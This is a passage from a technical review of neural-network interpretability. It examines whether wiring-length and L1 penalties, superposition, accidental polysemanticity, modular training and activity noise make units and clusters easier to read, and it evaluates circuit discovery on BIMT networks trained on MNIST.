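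A third kind of cost adds up the lengths of the wires and ignores their weights, so rescaling makes no difference.

| What the cost measures | Separate wires | Shared wire |
|---|---|---|
| Weight times length, before rescaling | 26 | 20 |
| Weight times length, after the best rescaling | 14.2 | 16.5 |
| Length of every wire, whatever its weight | 26 | 18 |

Whether the penalty favours shared or separate wires thus depends on its form. In Clune and colleagues' evolved networks, the penalty depended on the squared length of each connection but not on its weight, so it would favour a shared wire. BIMT multiplies weight by length, so it favours separate wires if training finds the best scales, and may favour sharing if it doesn't. The seRNN penalty covers only recurrent weights, so a long recurrent wire outside any loop can become very thin whether it is shared or separate, and the penalty hardly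 favours either.

The calculation also assumes that the features never occur together. If they do, $h$ is 3 and the outputs are −1 and 2 instead of 1 and 1, a squared error of 5. Before rescaling, sharing lowers the penalty by 6, or by 0.06 once multiplied by $\lambda = 0.01$. Sharing therefore reduces the total loss only if the features occur together on fewer than 1.2% of inputs.

### How much computation a few weights can hold

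In the wire example, the network only has to transport two features and separate them again. Superposition can save much more when a network computes many new features from the same inputs. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) studied networks that compute the AND of every pair of $m$ yes-or-no features. A network can use a separate unit for each pair, because $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ is 1 only if both features are active, but 1,000 features would then require 499,500 units.

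Their alternative gives each unit a random subset of the features. The unit adds them up and subtracts 1, so it responds whenever at least two features in its subset are active. To compute whether features 1 and 2 are both active, the network averages all the units whose subsets contain both. Suppose there are four such units, and only one of them also receives feature 7. If features 1 and 2 are active, all four units give 1. If features 1 and 7 are active, only one of the four gives 1, so the average is 0.25 when it should be 0. These false readings shrink with more units. If only a few features are active at once, the number of units needs to grow only as a power of $\log m$. When the inputs are themselves in superposition, Hänni and colleagues need roughly $m^{2/3}$ units.

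They also proved that each of these ANDs is approximately a weighted sum of the units in a wide enough network with random weights. Being able to decode a combination of features from a network is therefore weak evidence that training put it there.

How would a penalty on weights treat this scheme? Take 1,000 features, of which no more than two are active at once, and 2,000 units that each receive any given feature with a probability of one in ten. Each pair of features then shares about 20 units, and when one feature of the pair is active together with a third, the false reading is typically about 0.1. If all connections have length 1 and the network has to output all 499,500 pairs, the totals are roughly as follows:

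| | Dedicated units | Shared units |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | 499,500 | 2,000 |
| Non-zero weights | 1.5 million | 10.2 million |
| L1 penalty after rescaling | 1.7 million | 0.6 million |

A penalty on the number of connections favours dedicated units, while an L1 penalty favours shared ones, the reverse of the two-feature example. Averaging over 20 units requires 20 output weights, but each is a twentieth as large, so together they add no more to an L1 penalty than a single weight. All the pairs then share the input weights. If the network needs only a small share of the pairs, fewer than about 67,000, dedicated units have the lower L1 penalty too. The published BIMT tasks are far smaller than this, so we can't infer much from their readable diagrams about what the same penalty would do to a network with a great many features to compute.

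*Compressed Computation* (2025) studied the same pairwise task with plenty of weights but few units, and its subtitle calls the resulting circuits dense. A wiring-length penalty restricts weights instead. A BIMT network can have many spare units without longer wires, because a row of units stays the same width however many it holds.

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) limits how much a network can compute in this way by working out how large it must be to compute an arbitrary list of $m'$ pairwise ANDs. The basic argument counts the possible lists. With 100 input features there are 4,950 pairs, and an ordered list of 100 different pairs takes about 1,226 bits to specify. The same architecture must be able to compute every such list, so its weights must contain at least that much information. At 8 bits per weight, the network needs at least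 154 weights. A sparse network can store part of the information in the choice of which weights are zero. Adler and Shavit extend the argument to networks that make some mistakes.

In general, they show that computing $m'$ features requires on the order of $m' \log m'$ bits of parameters. In the networks they consider, which have a fixed number of bits per weight, it also requires at least about $\sqrt{m' \log m'}$ units, so a layer of $n$ units can compute at most about $n^2/\log n$ features. Their construction comes close to this minimum, with about $\sqrt{m'}\log m'$ units. A layer can represent many more features than it can compute, and the number it can represent may grow exponentially with $n$. These results leave out constant factors, so they don't give a limit for any particular diagram.

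Adler and Shavit point out that their bound limits how far a network can be made sparse without losing what it computes. This helps anyone who reads sparse networks, because deleting most of the weights limits how many separate computations can remain, even though it doesn't rule out superposition. The number of visible units is a poor guide to how many computations can remain, and the number of surviving weights, including faint ones, is a better guide.

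### Sharing by accident

A network can also put two features on one unit when it has plenty of units and gains nothing by sharing. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* calls this incidental polysemanticity and shows that regularization and noise can both cause it. In the random weights before training, each feature happens to have a slightly stronger connection to one unit than to the others. Training strengthens connections in proportion to their size, while an L1 penalty weakens them all at the same rate, so the strongest connection grows and the rest disappear. If two features start with their strongest connections to the same unit, both may end up there.

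In the simplest model, a network with linear hidden units has to reproduce its input, and every training example contains just one feature. Two features can then share a unit without any error if one has a weight of 1 and the other a weight of −1, because a ReLU at the output sets the negative value to zero. If the signs are the same, the features interfere and training separates them.

The chance that two features start out strongest on the same one of $m$ units is $1/m$, and the signs are opposite half the time. With $n$ features, the expected number of shared units is therefore about

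$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2} \times \frac{1}{2m} \approx \frac{n^2}{4m}$$

For 256 features, this gives about 64 shared units when there are 256 units and about 4 when there are 4,096. Experiments with networks in this range agreed with the formula. Spare units therefore reduce accidental sharing, but sharing becomes rare only when there are many times more units than features.

This is directly relevant to wiring penalties because penalizing activity in the model is the same as penalizing weights. Each example contains one feature with a value of 1, so the activity of the hidden units is just that feature's weights. A distance penalty might make collisions more common between neighbouring inputs. It pulls connections to nearby units less strongly towards zero, so each feature is effectively limited to the units close to it. If two neighbouring features are each assigned at random to one of the same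 10 nearby units, they have a one in ten chance of sharing a unit, however many other units the network has. Training the same network with and without distance in the loss and counting the shared units would test this prediction from the model.

Accidental sharing depends on features rarely occurring together, and when they do, some information is permanently lost. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three features have the values 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. One unit carries the first feature, and another carries the second minus the third, which is 0.2. A sparse autoencoder recovers 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the largest feature appears smaller than the first and the third is missing. Cui and colleagues prove that sparse autoencoders generally fail to recover the original features fully unless the features are extremely sparse. They propose a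 reweighting method that improves recovery, but no method could determine the original values with certainty from these two units alone, because the values 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would produce the same activity.

### When energy costs keep variables apart

Some penalties do favour units that each represent a single variable. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, worked out exactly when this happens in a simple network. Each unit's activity is a weighted sum of the input variables plus a bias and cannot be negative, and the variables must be perfectly recoverable from the units. Under these constraints, the network minimizes its average squared activity plus the squared size of its weights.

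The bias explains most of the result. Suppose two uncorrelated variables each range from −1 to 1. A unit that carries only one of them needs a bias of 1 to avoid negative activity, so the biases of two such units add $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$ to the energy penalty. A unit that carries their sum needs a bias of 2 if both variables can reach −1 at the same time. This adds 4, so separate units are better. But if the sum never falls below −1, a bias of 1 is enough and adds only 1, so the mixed unit is better.

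The full condition covers any number of variables and any correlations between them. Write $\bar s_j$ for variable $j$ minus its average, with its sign chosen so that it falls no further below zero than it rises above it. The best network gives each unit a single variable if and only if

$$\left(\min \sum_j w_j \bar s_j\right)^2 + \sum_{j \neq k} w_j w_k \langle \bar s_j \bar s_k \rangle > \sum_j \left(w_j \min \bar s_j\right)^2$$

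for every way $w$ of mixing two or more variables. The minima are over the data, and the angle brackets denote an average. The first term is the squared bias of a mixed unit, the second corrects for correlations, and the right-hand side adds up the squared biases of separate units. If all the corner combinations of every pair of variables occur, the condition holds, even if the variables are correlated.

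Dorrell and colleagues built a dataset in which removing a single point switched the best code from separate to mixed. They found similar patterns in networks that the theory does not cover. In one task, a network with a hidden layer of ReLUs received an image with a single lit pixel and had to report which region the pixel was in and where in that region it was. When the two answers were independent, the hidden units separated them, but only if the training included the energy penalties. Removing the corner combinations from the data made units mix the two answers. Removing the combinations along the diagonal did not, although it changed the data more.

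Recurrent networks behaved similarly. When Dorrell and colleagues trained them to produce two oscillations, the units mixed the two if one frequency was a whole multiple of the other, and otherwise kept them apart. In another task, a network had to track its position and its displacement from a reward. Its units coded the two separately when the reward was placed at random in at least some of the rooms, and mixed them when the reward was always in one of two fixed places.

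An important limit of the theory here is that it has no wiring-length penalty. Dorrell and colleagues list sparse connections and anatomical constraints among the effects that still need study. In their theory, the activity penalty determines whether codes are separate or mixed, regardless of the relative strength of the weight penalty. BIMT has no activity penalty. Adding one to the long-wire example would favour separate units, because at the original scale the shared unit has an activity of 1 for $a$ and 2 for $b$, so the squared activities sum to 5, compared with 2 for separate units.

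The goal-and-choice task probably has missing corners too, because a well-trained network rarely chooses an option that leads away from the goal. This would favour mixing in networks with an energy cost. But the missing corners can't explain why the seRNNs were more mixed than the L1 networks, because both groups learned the same task.

Some apparent mixing may also arise because a relevant variable was not measured. Dorrell and colleagues trained a recurrent network to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each unit followed just one object. When they analysed the network as if they knew about only two of the objects, units that followed the third appeared to respond to a mixture of those two. Similarly, a unit in the seRNN that seems to combine goal and choice, or one in the BIMT transformer that partly follows the slope, may simply follow a variable that nobody has measured.

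### The same number of weights on more units

If two features interfere because they share a unit, a network could avoid this by spreading the same number of weights over more units. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, using a network with one hidden layer. They split each hidden unit into several and divided its inputs among them so that no two shared an input. Since the new units also needed output weights, Kong and colleagues removed the smallest weights to keep the total number of non-zero weights the same, then continued training.

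In one test, networks received 32 yes-or-no inputs in eight groups of four and had to decide whether all four inputs in at least one group were active. A network with 8 hidden units got 78.7% of cases right. Splitting the hidden units into 16 raised accuracy to 99.4% when each group of inputs stayed together, and to 88.7% when the inputs were divided at random. All three networks would have the same number of lines in a connectivity diagram, so the line count alone does not show how much the features interfere.

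Even random splitting reduces collisions. Two groups of four inputs can collide on a unit only if all eight inputs reach it. After each unit is split in two, a given input reaches a given half with probability 1/2, so all eight reach that half with probability 1/256. There are now twice as many units, so the expected number of collisions falls to 1/128 of what it was. Splitting could also leave a group without any unit that receives all four of its inputs, but Kong and colleagues show that, with enough units, every group is still likely to have at least one.

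The approach also worked on image classification. When a network with 32 hidden units was expanded to four times as many, it matched an ordinary network with 1.2 times as many non-zero weights. In these tests, dividing the inputs by estimated features was no better than dividing them at random, which suggests that the estimates had missed the real features. The gains were largest when the original network had few units for its task. Adding units without keeping their inputs separate generally did worse, so the benefit didn't come from the extra units alone.

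A wiring-length penalty may produce some of this separation, because distant units tend to keep different local inputs. But it can also reduce separation by concentrating the surviving weights on a small part of the network, as BIMT often does. In the recurrent network, only about 100 of 400 units remained important. Kong and colleagues' results suggest that spreading those weights over some of the unused units, with separate inputs, might reduce interference without adding any lines to the diagram. They measured success by accuracy and the overlap between weights, so someone would still have to check whether the units in the larger network are easier to label.

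## Whether connected clusters do separate jobs

Even if a network's units are hard to label one by one, its clusters could still be understandable if each did one identifiable part of the task. A reader could then study the clusters and ignore the mixing inside them. This would require structural modularity and functional specialization to coincide. Studies that measured both found that they sometimes do, but the wiring alone rarely guarantees specialization.

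### A network that learned 20 tasks

The best evidence that the diagram reflects function comes from the BIMT recurrent network that Liu and colleagues trained on 20 simple cognitive tasks. The tasks come in families with shared subtasks, so a network can solve them well by having a group of units for each subtask and reusing it across tasks. To look for such groups, Liu and colleagues measured how much each unit's activity varied within each task, which gave every unit a profile of 20 numbers. They normalized the profiles and grouped units with similar profiles into functional clusters. When they coloured the units on the grid by cluster, the colours formed patches.

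Liu and colleagues used two measures to check that the patches were real. The first is the share of isolated units, meaning those with no member of their own cluster among their eight neighbours on the grid. The second is the average size of the clusters on the grid. Both should be low if similar units sit together, but some units will sit together by chance. For example, if 100 units in ten equal clusters fill a compact area at random, about 55% of the units away from the edge will have a neighbour from their own cluster. They therefore compared each network with 10,000 random rearrangements of its important units. Only the BIMT network scored well below its rearrangements on both measures. The result also held when the units were arranged in a single row.

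The comparison with L1 mostly tests layout, because the units of each functional cluster will be scattered in any network trained without a wiring-length penalty, however separate the clusters' jobs are. A fairer control would be to rearrange the units of a trained L1 network to shorten its wiring, then look for patches of units that do the same job. If patches appeared, the L1 network would already have had functional groups, and BIMT's contribution would have been to make them visible.

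### What task variance cannot show

Task variance measures how strongly a unit responds in each task, but not what it responds to. Suppose a task has two independent stimuli, $x$ and $y$, each with a variance of 1. Three units that follow $x$, $y$ and $(x+y)/\sqrt{2}$ respectively all have a task variance of 1. If their variances also match in the other tasks, all three will fall in the same cluster, even though the first two each follow one stimulus and the third mixes both. Units in a cluster are active in the same tasks, but one may hold a memory while another compares stimuli.

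The clusters also depend on the method. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, found that different measures of functional similarity gave different clusters in the same layer of the same network. Liu and colleagues warn that functional clusters can reflect correlations in the inputs and may disappear when those correlations change.

Task variance can also fail to show that two functions are separate. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks and compared two that have no computation in common. One requires responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other requires choosing the stronger of two stimuli. In networks with softplus units, a smooth relative of the ReLU, 74% of units were specialized for one of the two tasks. With tanh units,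 whose output levels off for large inputs, only 30% were.

Saha and colleagues then tried to damage each task without harming the other. They scored the result with an index that rises with damage to the targeted task and falls with damage to the other. Silencing groups of units chosen by task variance scored 0.59 in the softplus network and 0.00 in the tanh network. But when they rotated the space of unit activity and removed directions instead of units, the tanh network scored 0.37, and a more flexible linear transformation raised this to 0.47.

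If one unit in a two-unit network carries $a + b$ and the other carries $a - b$, silencing either one harms both variables. Removing only what the units have in common erases $a$ and leaves $b$ intact. The two functions are separate, but each unit contributes to both, so a diagram with one point per unit cannot show the separation. A lack of clusters is therefore weak evidence that a network has no division of labour.

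### Two modules and one shared bit

In the 20-task network, structure and function both developed during training, so it is hard to tell how one affects the other. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, fixed the structure in advance and measured the function. Their network had two recurrent modules of 25 units each. In the main experiment, each module received its own handwritten digit and had its own output, and the network's answer came from the module with the stronger output.

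The network had to report one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit if one was odd and the other even. Training used both versions of this rule to balance the task. The task is very well suited to a division of labour because, ideally, each module recognises its own digit and sends the other a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

Each module had all $25^2 = 625$ possible internal connections. Béna and Goodman controlled the fraction $p$ of the 625 possible connections in each direction between the modules. A share $1/(1+p)$ of all connections is then internal, against one half by chance, so the modularity score is

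$$Q = \frac{1}{1+p} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}$$

The highest possible score for two equal modules is 0.5. Setting $Q = 0.4$ gives $p = 1/9$, so a network at 80% of the maximum still has one in nine of its possible cross-connections:

| Cross-connections each way | Share of possible ones | Share of all connections that are internal | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 625 | 100% | 50% | 0.00 |
| 208 | 33% | 75% | 0.25 |
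| 69 | 11% | 90% | 0.40 |
| 10 | 1.6% | 98.4% | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.16% | 99.8% | 0.498 |

A diagram of the network at $Q = 0.4$ would show two dense clusters with relatively few connections between them. There are still 69 connections in each direction, although the task requires only one bit to pass between the clusters.

Béna and Goodman measured specialization in three ways:

- **Probing.** They froze the trained network and trained a separate one to identify each digit from the activity of a single module.
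- **Ablation.** They trained a new readout to identify the digits from both modules together, then silenced one module and measured the loss for each digit.
- **Correlation.** They checked whether a module's activity was more alike for pairs of inputs that shared one digit than for pairs that shared the other.

For each module, they rescaled the result so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1, then subtracted the value for one digit from the value for the other. The network's specialization is half the difference between its two modules' values, which is 1 if each module is tied to a different digit and 0 if both treat the digits alike. For the ideal solution, probing should give about 0.89 rather than 1, because a module that encodes only whether the other digit is odd or even still allows a correct guess one time in five, which is 0.11 after rescaling.

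On all three measures, specialization was weak even above $Q = 0.4$ and rose sharply only as $Q$ approached its maximum. Nearly all of the change corresponds to the last few rows of the table, where $Q$ hardly changes. The number of cross-connections, on a logarithmic scale, was a clearer guide to specialization than $Q$.

One reason is that information spreads quickly. With one in nine possible cross-connections present at random, about 95% of the units in a module receive direct input from the other module, and the dense internal wiring can bring it to the rest one step later. *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (2026) argues that structural modules become functional ones only if the multi-step paths through a network respect the module boundaries. Q counts only single steps and does not measure how much information each connection carries.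 Because an artificial unit sends a number rather than a bit, even one cross-connection could in principle distinguish all ten digits.

All three measures show what information a module holds, which may be more than it uses. A probe might read both digits from a module that uses only one of them to produce its output. The ablation test doesn't rule this out, because its readout was trained to name the digits, not to do the original task. The leak is a problem for someone reading the diagram either way, since a label such as "the module for the first digit" would be incomplete.

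### What made the modules specialize

Specialization depended heavily on the inputs. It fell when Béna and Goodman made the two digits equal more often, because knowing one digit then revealed a lot about the other. It was stronger when the modules instead received letters from separate sets, presumably because learning to read one set helps less with the other.

Having few connections or units also helped the modules specialise. The number of cross-connections mattered most when each module received only its own digit, but the number of units mattered most when both modules received both digits. In the second case, the modules divided the work only when each was too small to recognise both digits on its own. Every hidden unit in the seRNN receives the whole input, so by analogy, spare units could let each cluster do the whole task, however few connections there are between clusters.

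A five-unit bottleneck before the output also increased specialization, as did a shared output. With separate, competing outputs, one module often determined every decision and so needed information about both digits, while the other supplied it with context. Béna and Goodman point out that this is also a division of labour, although their measures don't detect it.

Specialization also changed from one time step to the next. With constant inputs and many cross-connections, it dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate and then stayed level. With noisy inputs, which bring new information at every step, it kept falling. In another experiment, each digit appeared at a random time. Both modules came to represent the first digit while it was the only one visible, and each moved towards its own digit once the other appeared. A connectivity diagram is the same at every step, so a label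 that fits a cluster at the start of a trial may be wrong by the end.

Béna and Goodman used small networks and imposed the modules themselves. A wiring penalty discourages cross-connections instead of fixing their number, so training can keep those the task needs. This could produce better-matched clusters than a fixed random set of connections does. Nobody seems to have applied the three measures to BIMT clusters, although the inputs and subtasks of the 20-task network are known and the tests would be easy to adapt.

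The effect of splitting a network into modules can depend on the size of its starting weights. Korte, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning*, compared a recurrent network of 50 units with one split into two modules of 25, with no recurrent connections between them. Each module received the inputs for one of two tasks. With large starting weights, the two networks performed similarly and represented the tasks in similar ways. With small starting weights, only the modular network arranged its activity by task similarity, using overlapping patterns for similar tasks and separate patterns for dissimilar ones. Korte and colleagues caution that the size of the starting weights also affects other aspects of training.

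### Penalizing connections between clusters

Instead of charging for distance and hoping for clusters, a designer can charge for connections that leave a cluster. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, had already found ways to make layered networks form better-separated clusters with little loss of accuracy. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, divided the units into equal blocks before training and rewarded the network for keeping its weights inside them:

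$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j \text{ in the same block}} W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}$$

The method shapes wiring well. With four blocks, random weights give a $C$ of about 0.25. The $C$ of Pythia-70m, a small language model, rose from 0.24 to 0.97 after two rounds of further training.

A later version of the paper, retitled *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, reports that the clustered networks show no more task specialization than ordinary ones. The February 2025 version had concluded that the clusters specialize. In a network that sorted images into ten classes, for instance, one cluster was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, and another for deer. Both versions report that the clustered networks have smaller circuits, which are the parts of the network that remain after pruning everything a given class doesn't need. In the image classifier, the ordinary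 network's circuits had 61% more parameters on average than the clustered network's.

The early results for trucks and deer came from the clustered network alone. With ten classes and four clusters, some classes will depend on one cluster more than on the others even if the division is arbitrary, so the test needed an ordinary network cut into the same blocks for comparison.

Golechha and colleagues did compare a clustered version of the language model GPT-2 with an ordinary one, switching on one cluster at a time. According to an appendix in the early version of the paper, their figure counts the clusters that failed on their own, although the main text says it shows that most samples in the clustered model needed only one or two clusters. By the appendix's definition, a count of one means that three of the four clusters could each handle the sample alone. Clusters that can replace one another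 are redundant, which is close to the opposite of specialized. No single cluster could handle the sample for about 30% of samples in the ordinary model and 1% in the clustered one.

The penalty can also reshape the wiring without changing the algorithm. Golechha and colleagues trained a small transformer to add modulo 113, and every part of it became fully clustered with no loss of accuracy. The frequencies in its embeddings looked very similar to those in ordinary networks, and the researchers concluded that it had learned the same algorithm.

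Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, tested the cluster penalty separately, on images from 100 classes. They divided a layer of 512 units into four modules and measured how much knowing an image's class helps predict which module responds most strongly. The score ranges from 0, if it doesn't help at all, to 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4. It was 0.036 with ordinary training and only slightly higher, 0.049, with the cluster penalty.

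A comparison method puts no penalty on weights. For each image, it keeps only the module with the strongest response active and sets the others to zero. Two extra terms in the loss reward a clear winner for each image and even use of the modules across images, and neither uses the class labels. This method raised the score to 0.649. Its accuracy was about the same as under the cluster penalty (57.8% against 57.7%) and one point below ordinary training.

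An ablation test gives a less one-sided picture. Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the module that responded to it most often, then silenced the modules one at a time. The table shows the loss of accuracy in percentage points for two layers:

| Training | Layer | Loss on the module's own classes | Loss on other classes | Effective number of modules with classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Second | 32.2 | 21.6 | 3.4 |
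| Ordinary | Third | 19.9 | 13.1 | 3.3 |
| Cluster penalty | Second | 37.4 | 15.5 | 2.5 |
| Cluster penalty | Third | 24.5 | 10.6 | 1.7 |
| Competition | Second | 22.4 | 11.4 | 4.0 |
| Competition | Third | 27.3 | 9.2 | 4.0 |

The ordinary network has no real modules, yet silencing an arbitrary block still hurts its "own" classes more, by 7 to 11 points. The results for trucks and deer lacked this control. The cluster penalty widens the gap to 14 and 22 points, so it seems to have some effect on function. But the last column suggests another explanation. If one module did nearly all the computation, it would own nearly all the classes. Silencing it would hurt them badly and silencing the others would do little, so the gap would be large without any division of labour. With competition, all four modules own similar numbers of classes, so the gap is better evidence of specialization.

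### Noise that makes mixing expensive

The competition method acts on activity rather than wiring, and other pressures on activity have had similar effects. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) describes recurrent networks trained to separate two mixed chaotic signals, with a penalty on the information shared between two groups of units. Each group came to connect mainly to one of the two outputs. An index of this separation averaged 0.17 with the penalty and 0.02 without it, though in some runs the groups separated only partly.

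The clearest link to wiring comes from Qian, Liang and Fiete's *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025). Their network had four inputs, three hidden layers of 32 units and four outputs, and each output was a different nonlinear function of one input. A fully modular solution would have four separate channels. Many more solutions mix the inputs in the early layers and separate them later, and ordinary training finds one of those.

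Qian and colleagues added random noise to the hidden units during training. Noise of constant size left the network mixed. When the noise grew with a unit's activity, as it does in real neurons, the connections sorted themselves into four groups. The reason lies in the error that the noise adds. For a network with one hidden layer, it is on average

$$\Delta L = \sigma^2 \sum_{j} |h_j|^{\alpha} \sum_k W_{kj}^2$$

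where $h_j$ is the activity of hidden unit $j$, $W_{kj}$ is its weight to output $k$, $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise and $\alpha$ sets how the noise depends on activity. If $\alpha = 0$, activity drops out and only the sum of squared weights remains. This is the common L2 penalty, which stays the same when the hidden code is rotated, so mixing costs nothing extra. If $\alpha$ is above zero, the cost of a connection depends on how active the unit behind it is.

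Suppose two independent inputs, spread evenly between −1 and 1, have to pass through two ReLU units. The units can carry one input each, or one can carry the sum and the other the difference, both divided by $\sqrt{2}$. As in the theory of Dorrell and colleagues, the mixed units need a larger bias (1.41 against 1) and are therefore more active on average. For $\alpha = 2$, the costs are as follows:

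| What the cost measures | Separate units | Mixed units |
|---|---|---|
| Squared weights (L2) | 4 | 4 |
| Absolute weights (L1) | 4 | 5.7 |
| Squared outgoing weights times squared activity | 2.7 | 4.7 |

Qian and colleagues used the last of these costs as a penalty, without any noise, and again got modular connectivity. They report that L1 made the connections sparse but not modular. In this example, though, L1 also favours separate units, which fits the BIMT formula networks that split into independent parts. The result may understate L1's effect on modularity, because Qian and colleagues' measure becomes unstable when many units are inactive, as happens with L1.

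The structure also followed the task when the task required some mixing. One version required combining two of the inputs before applying the nonlinear functions, and the network mixed them in its first layer. Another required combining two of the functions' outputs, and the network mixed those in its last layer. In both versions, it kept four separate channels everywhere else. A reader could see from the diagram where the network does the combining.

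These experiments suggest that structure and function align best when carrying unrelated information together puts a network at a disadvantage, whether through noise, an activity penalty or competition for inputs. Penalties on weights can have this effect in some tasks, as BIMT's formula networks show, but less directly. A natural next experiment would be to add the weighted-activity term to BIMT. The wiring penalty would keep connections short, and the new term would discourage unrelated signals from sharing a unit.

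The term worked much less well with tanh and sigmoid units, whose outputs level off. It also needs a lot of data, because only examples that lie close together on all inputs can show the network that an output doesn't depend on a given input. If it takes five intervals to cover the range of one input, four inputs have 625 combinations of intervals and six have 15,625. In the experiments, the number of examples needed for modules to form did grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

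Even modules that match the task exactly may compute only part of their functions. Qian and colleagues also built networks that began with four separate modules, one per input, followed by three fully connected layers. When the modules were one layer deep, the later layers computed part of the four nonlinear functions. When the modules were two or more layers deep, each one computed its whole function, up to a change of scale, although the later layers could have computed it instead.

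## Image classifiers and transformers: circuit size and single-neuron meaning

For most of the networks discussed so far, researchers knew what a correct account of the computation should contain, such as a square or a remainder. Nobody knows this for networks that process photographs or text, so researchers who train image classifiers and transformers with spatial penalties have used indirect measures. They measure how small a part of the network (a circuit) can produce a given behaviour and how selectively each unit responds, though the two measures can give conflicting results.

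### Handwritten digits

Liu and colleagues trained a BIMT network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They kept each image as a flat grid of pixels and stacked the layers above it, so connection lengths were measured in three dimensions. The network reached 98.0% accuracy, compared with 98.5% without BIMT, which means about 200 mistakes instead of 150 on the 10,000 test images.

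The trained network had dropped its connections to the pixels around the edge, which are always blank. Any penalty on weights would do this, because a weight from a pixel that is always zero cannot affect the error. The outputs for 1 and 7 had also become neighbours, probably because the digits are similar, Liu and colleagues think. But even if the ten outputs were placed randomly in a single row, any given pair would be neighbours one time in five.

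To see what the network had learned, they ranked the first-layer units by total weight, found 38 with high scores and drew each one's incoming weights as a picture. They describe the pictures as more than edge detectors and closer to the mid-level or high-level filters of a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. They did not name the 38 features, explain how these combine into an 8, or give a formula like the one for the crescent classifier.

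They did propose one general principle, "pattern mismatching", in which the network recognises a digit by the patterns the digit lacks. In the main text, they base this on mostly negative weights in the middle layer and mostly positive ones in the last layer, but in the appendix they report the opposite. In either case, a path through both layers usually has one negative weight, so a pattern in the first layer usually counts against a digit. But anyone labelling the middle units needs to know which signs are right, because those units are active when the patterns are absent under the main text's signs and when they are present under the appendix's.

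### Finding circuits automatically

A person may not need to label the features by eye if a program can find the relevant units. Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether BIMT makes the program's search easier. The study used the digit task and the five training methods that Liu and colleagues had compared on formulas.

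The search used activation patching. To look for units that detect circles, the program runs the network on an 8 and stores every unit's activity. It then runs the network on a 3, but replaces one unit's activity with the stored value. A unit matters if this moves the outputs towards those for the 8. The program tests every unit this way and keeps the few in each layer that bring the outputs closest to those for the 8. Nainani paired 3s with 8s and 5s with 6s to find circle detectors, and used pairs such as 9s and 4s to find straight-line detectors.

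The main score, the logit difference, is the distance between the circuit's outputs and the whole network's outputs, so lower is better:

| Training | Logit difference, circles | Logit difference, straight lines | Sparsity of circle circuit | Search time, circles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIMT | 1.27 ± 0.18 | 1.33 ± 0.30 | 98.6% | 93.8 s |
| L1 + local | 1.80 ± 0.29 | 1.47 ± 0.32 | 98.2% | 94.3 s |
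| L1 + swap | 1.95 ± 0.28 | 1.69 ± 0.38 | 96.3% | 94.8 s |
| L1 | 2.34 ± 0.49 | 1.38 ± 0.27 | 95.5% | 94.3 s |
| Dense | 8.94 ± 1.98 | 7.12 ± 1.59 | 86.4% | 95.4 s |

Most of the improvement comes from the L1 penalty. L1 alone closes 86% of the gap between the dense network and BIMT on circles and 99% on straight lines, where the difference between BIMT and L1 is well within the error of each.

The error ranges come from resampling the images, with one trained network per method, so they leave out the variation between training runs. The L1 + swap network gives a rough idea of that variation. Swaps only reorder the units, so this network should do as well as the L1 network, but it scored 0.39 better on circles and 0.31 worse on straight lines. BIMT's lead over L1 is 1.07 on circles, clearly larger than these differences, but only 0.05 on straight lines.

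Search times differed by less than 3% on both tasks. Nainani attributes BIMT's slightly faster search to a smaller search space. But the program tests every unit, including those with no useful connections left, and the five networks presumably have the same number of units. A sparse network would save much more time if the program skipped its idle units.

### Large outputs and large differences

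The logit difference is a raw distance, so it depends on how large a network's outputs are. Dividing all the weights and biases in the last layer by four does not change which digit the network or any of its circuits chooses for any image, but it cuts every logit difference to a quarter. A penalty on weights favours smaller outputs, so it could improve the score without improving the circuit.

The size of this effect depends on which error measure is used in training. With cross-entropy, the usual choice for classifiers, larger outputs keep reducing the error slightly even after the network classifies every training image correctly. The outputs of a dense network therefore keep growing, while a penalty limits their growth. But Liu and colleagues used squared error for the digits, which pushes the outputs toward fixed targets, and Nainani followed their default settings. If the targets were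 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others, all five networks should have had outputs of similar size, and the penalty would explain little of the difference.

In that case, the whole network's outputs would be close to a single 1 and nine 0s, so a useless circuit that always outputs zeros would have a logit difference of about 1, which is better than all ten scores in the table. Whichever error Nainani used, the logit difference is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the outputs.

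On 3s and 8s, BIMT's circle circuit classified 97.04% of images correctly and the L1 circuit 96.08%. BIMT's advantage is about one image in a hundred, much smaller than you would expect from the scores of 1.27 and 2.34.

It is also unclear whether these circuits detect circles. An 8 differs from a 3 in other ways, such as having more ink on the left, and units that respond to any of these differences could pass the test. Nainani expects a circle detector to respond to 0, 6, 8 and 9. The search for the circle circuit did not use 0s or 9s, so they would be a good test of whether it detects circles.

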